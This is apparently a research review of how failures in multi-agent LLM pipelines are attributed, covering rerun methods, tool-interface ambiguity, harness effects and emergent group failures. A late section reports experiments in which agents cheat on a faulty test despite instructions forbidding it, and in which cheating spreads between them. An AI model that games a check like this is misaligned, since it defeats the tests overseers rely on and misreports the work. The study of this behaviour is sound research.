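The experts sometimes disagreed because they had different ideas of a good run. In one example, the agents start by writing code. One analyst accepts this, but another, who expects them to search the web first, considers it a failure. Other disagreements may come from different thresholds for what counts as a failure. The experts marked all faulty steps and did not have to choose a decisive one, so MP-Bench does not measure how often they would have agreed on the main cause.

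In and colleagues had each model analyze a trace three times, then ranked the steps by how often the model marked them, instead of checking for one right step. They scored this ranking against the experts', giving more credit for putting widely marked steps near the top. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the hand-built system and 0.79 on the generated ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. They conclude that the models were capable enough, and that earlier studies found poor results because their benchmarks assumed one right answer.

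The experiment does not establish this conclusion, because it changed the traces, the models and the scoring all at once. Isolating the effect of scoring would require grading the same answers both ways. Ma and colleagues' results suggest that the conclusion is partly right. GPT-5 did much better on clear cases but still got nearly half of them wrong.

Many researchers still try to assign a failure to a single step. Wang, Wang and colleagues argue that the decisive error is the most actionable point for repair, and a developer does have to change something first. But the place to repair a failure need not be its cause. *ReplayRCA* (2026) makes this distinction explicit by crediting a diagnosis if the intervention based on it works, whether or not it addresses the earliest cause. The ranking in MP-Bench also gives developers a place to start, without treating the other marked steps as correct.

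Naming a single target for each failure is thus a sensible way to recommend repairs, but a tally of those recommendations is not a count of causes. As with the shop's expired policy, a repair on either side can work, so the choice of repair does not show which kind of failure occurred.

### What can a rerun establish?

Most attribution methods skip the rerun that their definition requires. For example, in *Who Broke the System?*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) have a model read the trace and estimate which correction would have rescued the run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp object that reading a finished trace cannot distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely occurred alongside it. Xia and colleagues point out that reruns are also problematic, because changing one step also changes later prompts, tool results and coordination.

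A rerun can succeed by luck, making the wrong step look like the cause of the failure. Suppose a pipeline succeeds on 30% of reruns, whichever step the analyst corrects. If the analyst tests ten steps with one rerun each, the chance that at least one correction appears to work is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. The analyst therefore needs to rerun the pipeline repeatedly, both with and without the correction. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) takes a similar approach, continuing a run repeatedly from intermediate points to measure the value of each partial run.

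A rerun also has to start from the same situation as the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 intermediate states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, using a fixed program in place of a model. Restored copies of each state matched each other but differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

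The saved states omitted the position in the random number sequence, and including it removed the differences. The final scores were the same in every case, so checking only the outcomes would have missed the problem. In the shop, a similar omission could mean that the payment tool times out in the original run but not in the rerun, and the analyst would credit the correction for the success.

Ma and colleagues intervened by editing a message or plan at the suspected step and letting the agents continue from there. This rescued 18% of the failed attempts on one set of research tasks, 28% on another, and 49% on a set of math problems. They also found that several different edits could each rescue the same task.

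The edits covered only the orchestrator's plans and its instructions to other agents, because improving the other agents would have required changing the system itself. A successful edit therefore shows that a better message was enough to prevent the failure, but not that the original message was at fault, since a more capable receiver might have handled it.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* instead tests for a point after which success is no longer possible. Replay verified such a decisive step in only 11.1% of failures on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and the share varied with the agent, the domain and the benchmark. In the other failures, the agent could apparently still have recovered.

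The choice of test can change which part appears responsible. In the run with the forgotten $20 refund, the earliest decisive error is the planning agent's handoff, the last chance to prevent the failure is the checking agent's approval, and the point of no return is the payment, which the refund tool made exactly as requested.

### Failures without an error signal

When a system crashes, the error message gives a starting point for finding the cause. But in *MAESTRO*, which ran 12 multi-agent systems repeatedly, about 75% of failures produced no error signal. The systems finished normally but gave an incomplete or wrong answer. The runs used small models from 2024 and 2025, so the share may differ for current systems.

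MAESTRO also gave three model judges the same final responses, correct answers and list of failure types. The judges often agreed on whether a run had failed but not on how. When one system replied that its tools could not determine the country it was asked about, one judge classified the reply as an empty answer and another as a wrong fact. A judge that sees only the messages can also miss a failure. For example, if a system repeats the correct answer in an endless review loop, the judge may count the run as a success even though the system never delivered a final answer.

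In another recurring pattern, an agent found the correct answer, but the agent that revised the plan kept rejecting it until time ran out. MAESTRO cites this as evidence that failures often cannot be traced to a single component, but the example does not quite prove that. The rejection was a component fault if the reviser's instructions and the message were clear, but an interface mismatch if the reviser required a source and the other agent had no instruction to provide one. The label "timeout" does not distinguish these cases, but an analyst could test which occurred by adding the source to the message and rerunning the reviser alone.

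### How far can a percentage for interface failures move?

Suppose an analyst examines 100 failures and finds 50 that clearly lie inside a component, 20 that clearly lie at an interface, and 30 that a change on either side of an interface would have prevented. The interface share is 20% if the 30 count as component failures and 50% if they count as interface failures. More careful reading would not narrow this range, because the analyst already knows everything relevant about the 30 cases.

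The only available estimate of this group's size comes from the review by Ma and colleagues, where coordination between agents made 5 of 29 labels uncertain (17%, with a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 36%). If that figure holds elsewhere, the choice of convention could change a published interface share by about 17 percentage points, even with no labelling mistakes.

Labelling mistakes add a separate distortion. Zhang and colleagues found that totals were more reliable than individual labels. All three of their methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as most often responsible in Magentic-One, although they usually named the wrong step. This is good evidence that totals can show which part to examine first, but the percentages can be wrong even if the ranking is right.

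If the true interface share is 30%, and a labeller puts 20% of each kind of failure in the wrong category, the measured share will be

$$0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.38$$

The mistakes do not cancel out, because there are more component faults than interface faults to mislabel. A larger sample would give the same 38% with a smaller margin of error. The analyst could correct for this with traces whose labels are known to be right, but no such labels exist for failures that either side could have prevented.

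A study can avoid some of this by reporting separate numbers for component failures, interface failures and failures that could count as either, and by stating which rule it used for the last group. The MAST labels do not record that group separately, so labelling thousands more traces in the same way would leave the gap between 12% and 40% about as wide as it is now.

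## Do better models or better interfaces remove these failures?

Changing one part of a pipeline and rerunning it tests causes more directly than labelling failures does. Experiments of this kind in 2026 show that stronger models remove many failures, including some that an analyst would place at an interface. But if a tool gives the same reply in two situations that call for different actions, even a perfect model can't be sure of choosing the right action.

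### What stronger models fix

If a payment goes through but the reply is lost, a careful agent checks the account before paying again. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models on faults like this in six simulated services, with the same tasks, tools and faults for every model. In three of the faults, the agent could find out what had happened by checking immediately. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, duplicated an action in 83% of these runs, although it completed only 87% of the planned tests. GPT-5.4 mini did so in 21%, and GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in none.

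Every model had the same unhelpful tools, so the difference comes from the models. An analyst might still have classified the duplicate payments as interface failures, because the tool's timeout did not show whether the payment had succeeded. A model that checks whether the payment went through before retrying can avoid duplicates, but the interface flaw remains.

Stronger models also depend less on wording. Li's instructions ended with a request to perform every action exactly once. Without that sentence, duplicates on the same three faults rose from 29% to 51% for the weaker models, but only from 4% to 7% for the stronger ones.

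*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) found a similar gap with idempotency keys, which prevent duplicates the way the refund identifier in the shop's worksheet does. After a timeout, GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the tool description labeled an extra key "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it labeled the key "Candidate recovery key". The larger GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra reused the valid key every time.

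Broader comparisons support the same conclusion. They vary the harness, which is the code that assembles the model's input, runs its tool calls and returns the results. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents, the scores of 12 models in one harness differed by up to 16.8 percentage points, while changing the harness around a fixed model moved the score by 4.9 to 7.2 points. Most failures other than timeouts and exhausted resources came from misunderstanding the task or choosing a wrong approach.

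*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) bases the 4.9-point figure on five harnesses. Twelve models will usually span a wider range than five harnesses, even if both vary equally. For normally distributed scores, 12 draws span about 1.4 times the range of five, so the models were still about 2.5 times as variable as the harnesses.

The same paper cites a study of software repair in which capable models did as well with only a command line as with a richer set of tools, and at lower cost. However, it also cites a finding that models trained on runs from one harness scored up to 29 points lower in another. Part of a model's apparent ability is therefore familiarity with a particular interface.

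### Can one strong model replace a team?

A developer can also avoid bad handoffs between agents by using a single model. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared a single model, which answers five times and takes a majority vote, with six frameworks that automatically design agent teams. The tests used GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro on science questions, hard mathematics, software repair and web research. The single model usually matched or beat the teams, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The teams were clearly better only in mathematics, with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

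On these tasks, a single GPT-5 also beat teams of GPT-4o agents while using less than half as many tokens (the pieces of text that models process), so a better model improved results more than a more elaborate pipeline did.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared single agents with teams of agents, giving both the same number of thinking tokens. The single agents matched or beat the teams on questions that require linking several facts. Tran and Kiela argue on theoretical grounds that a message can lose information about the task but cannot contain more than its sender had, so a team has no advantage over a single agent that uses its whole context perfectly.

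A well-designed team of agents can compensate for a model's imperfect use of long contexts. Jwalapuram and colleagues built a task in which the model has to find several investors' trades in long price tables. They also hand-wrote a pipeline that gave each agent only one investor's data and left the coordination and final comparison to ordinary code. According to the figures reproduced in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026), GPT-5 scored 57.0 with majority voting and 96.5 with this pipeline, which cost about 16% more. That removes about nine-tenths of the errors without changing the model. GPT-4o's score barely moved, from 22.1 to 22.6, so the design helped only the model that could already do the individual steps.

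Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) report another exception in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* Teams of small models beat much larger single models on tool-heavy tasks, even when the large models had the same kind of tools. The coordinating model's ability mattered more than the other agents' ability.

Anchan and Sen explain such results as a trade-off between two costs. A single agent makes more errors as its context fills up, while a team loses information at each handoff. They measure errors by the negative logarithm of the success probability, so that the costs of successive steps add up. Suppose this cost rises by λ for each token in the context, each step adds *k* tokens, each handoff note has *s* tokens, and each handoff costs *h*. If every step goes to a fresh agent, the team does better once the number of steps *L* satisfies

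$$L > \frac{2(h+\lambda s)}{\lambda k}$$

With the illustrative values (λ = 0.000005, *k* = 400, *s* = 300 and *h* = 0.02), a team does better than a single agent on tasks of 22 steps or more. If a better model halved λ but left *h* unchanged, a single agent would do better on tasks of up to 41 steps. Better long-context models should therefore make teams unnecessary for more tasks, unless those models also write better handoff notes.

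They tested the theory with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, which had to keep a running balance through a list of transactions. They used measurements of single-agent runs and handoffs to predict that a team of agents handling five steps each would outperform one agent on tasks of 10 or more steps. The team did better at 20, 50 and 100 steps, with success rates within 9 percentage points of the predictions. They ran no tasks shorter than 20 steps, so the experiment did not test the point at which the team starts to outperform the single agent.

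An earlier trial with the same model shows how a weakness in the model can appear as a format error. Anchan and Sen put up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text between an instruction to end with an answer line and the arithmetic problem. At the longest setting, 51 of 200 replies lacked the answer line, although 47 of those 51 contained the right number. A strict parser would have rejected all 51. Repeating the instruction next to the problem might prevent this, in which case a change to the interface would compensate for the model's weakness.

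### When the harness decides the outcome

*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) describes two runs in which the same model, Kimi K3, used a command that made an image editor hang. One harness stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout, and the model found another way to finish the task. The other harness had no time limit, so the model received no sign that the command had hung, and the run failed.

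The researchers examined ten pairs of runs like this, in which the same model attempted the same task in two harnesses. The model initiated 180 of the 192 responses to signs of failure, but the outcome usually depended on whether the harness returned the failure as usable feedback. A strong model can partly make up for a missing time limit, as GPT-6 did by setting its own on 56% to 67% of its commands in the harness that lacked one. The models were also at fault in some cases, because agents in failing runs tended to dismiss or skip warnings from their own tests.

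*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) found that the harness accounted for more of the variation in scores than the model did. It used three models chosen for their similar coding scores and three harness configurations chosen because they differed in important ways. Comparing a weak model with a strong one in two similar harnesses would give the opposite result, so the finding does not contradict *Agents' Last Exam*.

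The best harness also depends on the model. *When Agents Fail: Model or Harness—Who's to Blame?* (Shao Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in four general-purpose harnesses, and the ranking of the harnesses changed with the model and the benchmark.

A new harness can replace one failure with another. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a GLM model acted too early in 66% of cases in one harness. In a second harness, it acted too early in 29% of cases but took no action in 37%, so it failed just as often. A developer who counted only early actions would have concluded that the second harness removed more than half of the failures.

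Larger changes to the surrounding code can help a lot. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that diagnose faults in computer services. The agents missed evidence mostly because they had never retrieved it, and seldom ignored evidence already in their context. The researchers then let an ordinary program choose which service to examine next and track the findings, while the model judged only the evidence about one service at a time. Their measure of accuracy across repeated runs rose sevenfold on average. The new system changed the search, the memory and the model's task together, so the gain is not the effect of any single interface.

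### Changing only the tool's interface

To isolate the interface, Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, built a benchmark called AFT-Bench. Each comparison keeps the task, the underlying service, the injected fault and the model fixed, and changes only what the tool reports or guarantees. Wang ran it with Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Fault | What the better interface adds | Average improvement, in percentage points (95% interval) |
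|---|---|---|
| The reply gets lost after the action takes effect | A guarantee that repeating the request has no second effect | 56.9 fewer duplicate effects (37.5 to 76.4) |
| Data or permissions change before the action | A check of both at the moment of the action | 50.0 fewer unsafe actions (30.6 to 68.1) |
| The tool misreports the outcome | A way to verify the actual outcome | 27.8 fewer false claims about the outcome (18.1 to 37.5) |
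| The connection drops | A way to resume the same request | 100 more recoveries |
| The running program loses its memory | A record of the request stored elsewhere | 100 more recoveries |

The two 100-point results follow almost directly from the test's design, because an agent can't resume a request if its tool doesn't support it. The reductions in duplicate and unsafe actions are more informative, because a model could in principle have avoided some of these errors by acting more cautiously. A smaller test with a real database gave similar results, with nine duplicates and three unsafe actions under the weaker interfaces and none under the stronger ones.

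Individual models differ widely from these averages. The ability to verify outcomes reduced false claims by 47.9 points for DeepSeek and 35.4 for Qwen, but not at all for GPT-5.6 Sol, which already reported outcomes cautiously enough to avoid them. It also gained less than the other models from protection against duplicates. For these failures, a better model and a better interface are partly substitutes.

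Wang injected every fault, so the results measure how much an interface helps once a fault occurs. The benchmark does not estimate how often such faults occur in practice. If replies get lost in one refund out of 10,000, a reduction of 56.9 points would prevent about one duplicate in 17,600 refunds.

### Why a better model may not be enough

Wang argues on theoretical grounds that there are some failures no model can avoid. The late refund confirmation in the shop's worksheet is an example. A timeout looks the same whether or not the shop has paid, but a second request is wrong if it has and necessary if it hasn't.

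Wang calls this operational ambiguity. Let *h* and *h′* be the two histories, Γ what the interface shows of each, and *A* the set of next actions that are safe. The interface is ambiguous if

$$\Gamma(h)=\Gamma(h') \quad\text{and}\quad A(h)\cap A(h')=\varnothing$$

Suppose the agent requests the refund again with probability *q* after a timeout. The agent sees the same history whether or not the first refund went through, so *q* is the same in both cases. The agent is wrong with probability *q* if the refund went through and 1 − *q* if it did not. These probabilities add up to 1, so the agent will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases, however capable the model is.

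Knowing how often timed-out refund requests succeed helps an agent choose a policy, but it will still fail some customers. If 80% of these requests succeed, the best policy is never to retry, which leaves the other 20% of customers without their money. A smarter model could not do better without more information.

The shop can solve the problem in two ways:

- **Reveal the state.** A status query that returns "paid" or "not paid" makes the two histories look different, so the agent can choose the right action for each.
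- **Make a retry harmless.** The refund identifier from the worksheet makes a second request safe in both cases, so the agent doesn't need to know which one it is in.

The argument holds only if no action is safe in both cases. If the agent can pass the case to a person who can see the bank account, that is safe in both, although the customer has to wait. If the agent can look up the payment itself, that is usually even better. How much the argument matters in practice therefore depends on how often a lookup settles the question.

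### How often does checking settle the question?

Li's experiment tests this directly, because most of its tools let the agent look up what had happened. The results depend on the fault. The table shows how often agents duplicated an action, first with the original tools and then with tools that accept an idempotency key on every action that would otherwise repeat:

| Fault | Six strongest models, original tools | Four models, original tools | Same four models, keys available |
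|---|---|---|---|
| The action takes effect, but the reply gets lost | 0.5% | 9% | 4% |
| The action takes effect, but the server reports an error | 8% | 21% | 6% |
| The request times out and takes effect later | 56% | 61% | 9% |
| The network delivers the request twice | 74% | 74% | 7% |

(The group of four includes one weaker model.)

Operational ambiguity almost disappears in Wang's main example, a lost reply, once a capable model can look up the result. But it returns if the request is still on its way when the model checks. Suppose the refund request times out after 30 seconds. The agent checks the payment history at 40 seconds, finds nothing and requests the refund again. At 90 seconds the original request goes through, and the shop has paid twice.

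Li proves that checking alone can't solve this problem. An agent that always completes the refund when the original request has failed must eventually repeat the request. If the original request is only delayed and takes effect after that, the agent will have seen the same things beforehand, so it will also have repeated the request. The agent can avoid this only if there is a known limit on how long a request can remain in transit.

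Waiting works well if requests always take effect within a short time. When they took effect after exactly 90 seconds, software that made agents wait 120 seconds before checking got the correct result in 99% of runs. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting an hour gave only 84%. With idempotency keys, the agents reached 92% in less than a minute on average. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. Most of the remaining duplicates occurred because the agent had sent its first request without a key.

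A misleading check can cause more duplicates than no check. With the original tools, the strongest models duplicated about 30% of the actions they could look up, but 13% of those they could not, because for those they usually asked a person. In another test, GPT-6 Sol was told that a software layer Li had added would check before any repeated request. The model then asked a person for help less often, and its duplication rate for delayed requests rose from 50% to 71%.

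The 74% for requests that arrive twice mainly reflects how many of Li's simulated tools lacked keys, and is little evidence about the models. The agent receives an ordinary success message, so it has no reason to act, and nearly every model scored the same. Li also chose the mix of faults, so the experiment does not show how often checking fails in real services.

Even rare delays could matter, though. Suppose that among refunds that time out but still go through, 90% are complete when the agent checks and 10% arrive later. At the strongest models' rates, the shop would pay twice in about 6% of these cases (0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 56%), and more than nine-tenths of the duplicates would come from the delayed requests. As models get better at handling lost replies, a growing share of the remaining failures can be prevented only by changing the tool. The shop might not notice the duplicates, because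 agents reported the task as complete in 90% of the runs that had one.

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, report a larger benefit from checking. They kept the model fixed (Gemini Flash-Lite) and added software that checks the result before any retry and attaches idempotency keys. At the highest fault level, the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 72% to 20% on one task and from 76% to 20% on another. But they told the comparison agent to retry without checking and to leave out the keys, so the experiment shows the harm of blind retries but doesn't measure how much the software would help a model that checks on its own.

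### Repairing an agent team

The best-known argument for improving design rather than models comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, the paper that introduced the MAST taxonomy. Cemri and colleagues repaired ChatDev, a multi-agent system that simulates a software company, and reran it with the same model, GPT-4o, on 32 programming tasks.

One repair rewrote the agents' role instructions. The agent acting as product officer had sometimes ended discussions before the chief executive agreed, so the new instructions let only the more senior agent end them. The other repair changed the order of work so that the process, which had originally moved through its phases once, could return to earlier phases until the chief technology officer confirmed that the program satisfied every review.

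| Version of ChatDev | Tasks solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 of 32 | 25.0% |
| New role instructions | 11 of 32 | 34.4% |
| Repeated review | 13 of 32 | 40.6% |

The gains are 9.4 and 15.6 percentage points. Cemri and colleagues conclude from them that many failures come from how the agents work together, and they conjecture that better models alone will not remove these failures. They compare agent teams to human organizations, which can fail badly even when every member is competent.

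The evidence for this conclusion is weak. A gain of five tasks out of 32 could be due to chance. Even if the repeated review led to five new solutions and no losses, a two-sided sign test would give p = 0.06. On HumanEval, an easier programming benchmark, the same repairs raised the score from 89.6% to only 90.3% and 91.5%. Similar repairs to a team that solves math problems helped when the team used GPT-4o, but with GPT-4, a new division of roles made no significant difference.

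Their own data also show large effects of the model. They ran two frameworks with two open models and counted each type of failure. Adding up the counts over 100 runs of each combination gives:

| | ChatDev | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama (7 billion parameters) | 801 | 580 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (32 billion parameters) | 293 | 213 |

Changing the model removed 63% of the failures in both frameworks, while changing the framework removed 27% or 28%. The two models differed greatly in size and ability, so this comparison favors the model as an explanation. In a separate comparison using GPT-4o in both frameworks, MetaGPT had 60% to 68% fewer system-design and inter-agent failures than ChatDev, but 56% more verification failures.

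The better of the repaired versions of ChatDev still failed on 19 of the 32 tasks. Cemri and colleagues accept that larger changes are needed, possibly to the models as well. They did not run the repaired ChatDev with a stronger model, so it is unknown how many of those 19 tasks a stronger model would have solved.

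## Which failures arise when every part works as specified, and can they be foreseen?

The shop could still pay a customer twice if two correct runs of the pipeline collide, even with the best model and a repair for every mismatch in its worksheet. Failures like this, in which every part and exchange meets its specification, do occur. But in the largest experiments on groups of agents, most failures happen because agents make errors or break rules after reading what other agents wrote. An analyst can foresee these failures from a list of exchanges, but would need tests to learn how common they are.

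### Accidents without a broken part

In 2014, a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting it after maintenance and warming it with liquid ethylbenzene. The ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst pellets inside, which everyone had believed it could not do, and produced gas. When the liquid in a connected vessel rose too high, an automatic system closed the line to the flare, as designed, to keep liquid out. This also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose too fast for the relief devices.

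The protective devices at Moerdijk worked until the reactor burst. Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, uses this case in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) to argue that engineers should treat safety as a problem of control rather than of failure. She argues that accidents in which the components were "all independently working as designed" are increasing, largely because software allows more interactions than designers can predict.

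In this view, a controller is a person or program that makes decisions using a process model, its picture of the current state of whatever it controls. If the picture is wrong, sound decisions can still cause a loss. The Moerdijk operators added heat because they thought the reactor was starting up too slowly, and their instruments did not show how fast the temperature was rising. In an agent pipeline, the language model's context serves as the process model.

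An interface worksheet could have included some of these causes. The absent rate of temperature change counts as a missing message from the reactor to the operators. The belief about ethylbenzene was stale, because the catalyst's composition had changed since the original tests and nobody had repeated them. Closing the flare line is harder to fit into the worksheet, since it was the correct response to the liquid but the wrong one to the gas.

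The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he concluded that systems with both interactive complexity and tight coupling will have accidents that nobody can foresee or prevent. Dulac, Marais and Leveson explain these two properties in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011). A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that people cannot see or immediately understand. It has tight coupling if a change in one part quickly affects many others.

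Perrow's accidents begin with separate failures that combine, so a multiple-failure FMEA could in principle include them. Leveson's can happen without any failure.

Dulac and colleagues accept that engineers usually cannot predict every accident, but argue that they can still prevent whole classes of them. Lifeboats, for instance, are useful whatever causes a ship to sink. They also think Perrow was too pessimistic because the only remedy he considered was redundancy, which adds complexity. In 1966, for example, a piece of metal added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan for extra safety broke off and blocked the coolant, melting part of the core. Loosening the coupling between parts often works better. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors with limited handoffs between them, and keeps aircraft far enough apart that controllers have time to correct a mistake.

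### Failures that need several agents

The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organization, makes a similar argument about language models in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*: "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." It describes six failure modes for agents controlled by one organization and illustrates each with an invented example. The last column below shows how each example is classified under the definitions used here.

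| Failure mode | Example | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading unreliability | A forecasting agent misreads 10.5K units on a chart as 105K, and other agents order materials and trucks to match | Component fault that spreads |
| Poor communication | A grid agent calls a substation "stable", meaning fragile but within limits, and another agent tells the public that power is back | Interface mismatch |
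| Monoculture | Five fraud detectors built on one model all miss the same new scheme | Common cause |
| Conformity | One agent on a panel argues for social-media advertising, and the others fall in line | Component fault or emergent interaction |
| Poor modelling of other agents | One agent orders a huge stock of game consoles while another raises their price by 250% | Missing exchange |
| Mixed motives | One agent tries to keep products in stock, and another tries to keep cash out of unsold stock | Emergent interaction |

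An interface worksheet would have no row for the game consoles, because the ordering agent and the pricing agent don't send each other anything. To find the problem, the analyst would have to check the empty cells of the interface matrix for pairs of agents that affect the same thing.

In the mixed-motives example, the cash agent delays orders, so the stock agent marks every order as critical. The cash agent then requires the finance chief's approval for orders above $10,000, and the stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. The company loses its bulk discounts and still runs out of some products. Splitting orders to avoid approval could count as a component fault if the agent's instructions forbade it, but the agents were in conflict before then. An analyst could have found the conflict by comparing their goals. The shop would create the same kind of conflict if it scored its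 planning agent on fast refunds and its checking agent on low payouts.

### Do agents talk one another into wrong answers?

Pitre, Hou and colleagues ran 7,300 tasks with groups of agents, mostly small open models, to study how discussions go wrong (*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, 2026). In the typical setup, each agent first answered alone. The agents then saw one another's answers, explanations and stated confidence, and could revise their own answers for up to five rounds. The groups gave a wrong final answer 3,543 times, and 3,211 of those discussions lasted more than one round.

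A language model labelled the errors in these 3,211 discussions. The number of errors peaked in the second round, just after the agents first saw their peers' answers. In 32.8% of the failed discussions, the agents converged because others agreed, without checking the answer independently.

An interface worksheet could list this failure in a row called "peer answer treated as evidence". The sender offers a guess, and the receiver treats it as support for a conclusion. The local effect is that the receiver gives up its own answer. The row would also list a repair, such as requiring the receiver to check the evidence before changing its answer.

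The row would not show how much harm the failure does. For that, we can compare the majority's first answer with the group's final answer, which Pitre and colleagues did for the six sets of tasks that did not involve coding:

| First majority | Final answer | Share of discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 40.6% |
| Wrong | Right | 20.7% |
| Right | Right | 35.0% |
| Right | Wrong | 3.6% |

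Discussion corrected a wrong majority almost six times as often as it overturned a right one. About 92% of the wrong final answers started with a wrong majority that the group did not correct. On ethics questions, however, discussion changed 12.3% of the answers from right to wrong and corrected only 3.3%.

Peer pressure still caused errors. In 13.5% of discussions, the group overrode a correct minority and ended with a wrong answer. That share rose from 11.4% with three agents to 17.7% with seven. Testing each agent alone could not have revealed this failure.

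The study's comparison of failed and successful discussions is less convincing. It found premature agreement in 71% of failures and 20% of successes, but the prompt for labelling failures assumed that something had gone wrong, while the prompt for successes did not reveal the outcome. In a separate set of 304 discussions, the researchers paired discussions that reached right and wrong answers to the same question and hid the outcome from the labelling model. Premature agreement was about equally common in both groups, so it may not explain why some discussions fail.

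On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, giving agents access to retrieval cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven made no significant difference.

### Does cheating spread between agents?

Agents can also learn bad behavior from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied reward hacking, or passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, most of them running GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent was given a programming problem in which one visible test required a wrong answer. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy that test and told agents to report a task they could not complete.

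When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read a shared record of their teammates' code, and a program labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% then cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Each cheat is a component fault under the definitions used here, because the agent broke an explicit instruction. A test of one agent could have caught it if the agent's input had included the shared record. Vaid did essentially this in several experiments by planting a record that contained a real agent's cheat. Testing an agent alone is misleading only if the test leaves out what other agents would send it.

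The row "peer answer treated as evidence" would point to the right exchange, and the guide word "same words, different meaning" would help explain the failure. The program used "accepted" to mean that the code had passed the visible tests, but many agents apparently took it to mean that the method was permitted. When lone agents saw an empty record and a sentence explaining that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. In teams with an empty record and no such sentence, 4 of 68 did.

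A more accurate label only partly fixes the problem. Copying fell from 96% to 68% with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. Other agents can still see the rejected code, which passes the faulty test. Removing rejected cheats from the record might help, but Vaid did not test this.

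Messages can also interact, and an analysis that puts each one in a separate row would miss this. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the teammate's cheat had no label, but 82% did when it was labelled "accepted". An analyst who tested the warning only with unlabelled code would overestimate how well it prevents cheating.

To see whether cheating spreads further, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. In networks without warnings, the share of the other agents that cheated on one programming problem rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

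Copying the planted cheat cannot explain most of the early cheating. Of the 191 agents in a network that were not planted, about 21 (11%) cheated in the first round, but only six agents could see the planted cheat. A smaller experiment suggests that seeing honest teammates fail can also start the cheating. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none of those who saw an empty record.

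The effect also depends on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. On a second programming problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated.

### What would make a failure unanalyzable?

Calling a failure unanalyzable could mean that it is missing from a part-by-part list of failures, that nobody could predict it before deployment, or that nobody can explain it afterwards. The evidence differs for each meaning.

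A list of parts misses conformity and copied cheating because both depend on what one agent receives from another, but a list of exchanges can include them. Perrow's "System Accidents" makes the related point that an interface can properly count as a part of the system. A list of exchanges still misses failures that spread without a message, through something the agents share, such as the price of the game consoles or the load on a database. An analyst can cover some of these by adding rows for shared resources and for conflicts between goals.

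Kinds of failure are easier to predict before deployment than their rates. The Gradient Institute described conformity 16 months before Vaid published the cheating experiments. But the shop could not have used any worksheet to predict whether an accepted cheat would lead 96% of its agents to cheat, as with GPT-5.6 Luna in one experiment, or none, as with Claude Opus 5.5.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that a team's structure makes its pattern of errors predictable. They wrote down predictions for five team structures, then had a team with each structure forecast 100 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a betting site for future events. All agents used Claude Opus 4.6 with the same tools.

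They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). It has three components:

$$B = \text{UNC} + \text{REL} - \text{RES}$$

UNC depends only on the questions. REL is the calibration error, which is high if, for example, events forecast at 70% happen only half the time. RES measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. A good forecaster has a low REL and a high RES.

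| Structure | Prediction | REL | RES | Result according to the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents, averaged | Moderate REL, high RES | 0.020 | 0.110 | Upheld |
| Debate | REL improves and RES falls over the rounds | 0.020 | 0.100 | Partly upheld |
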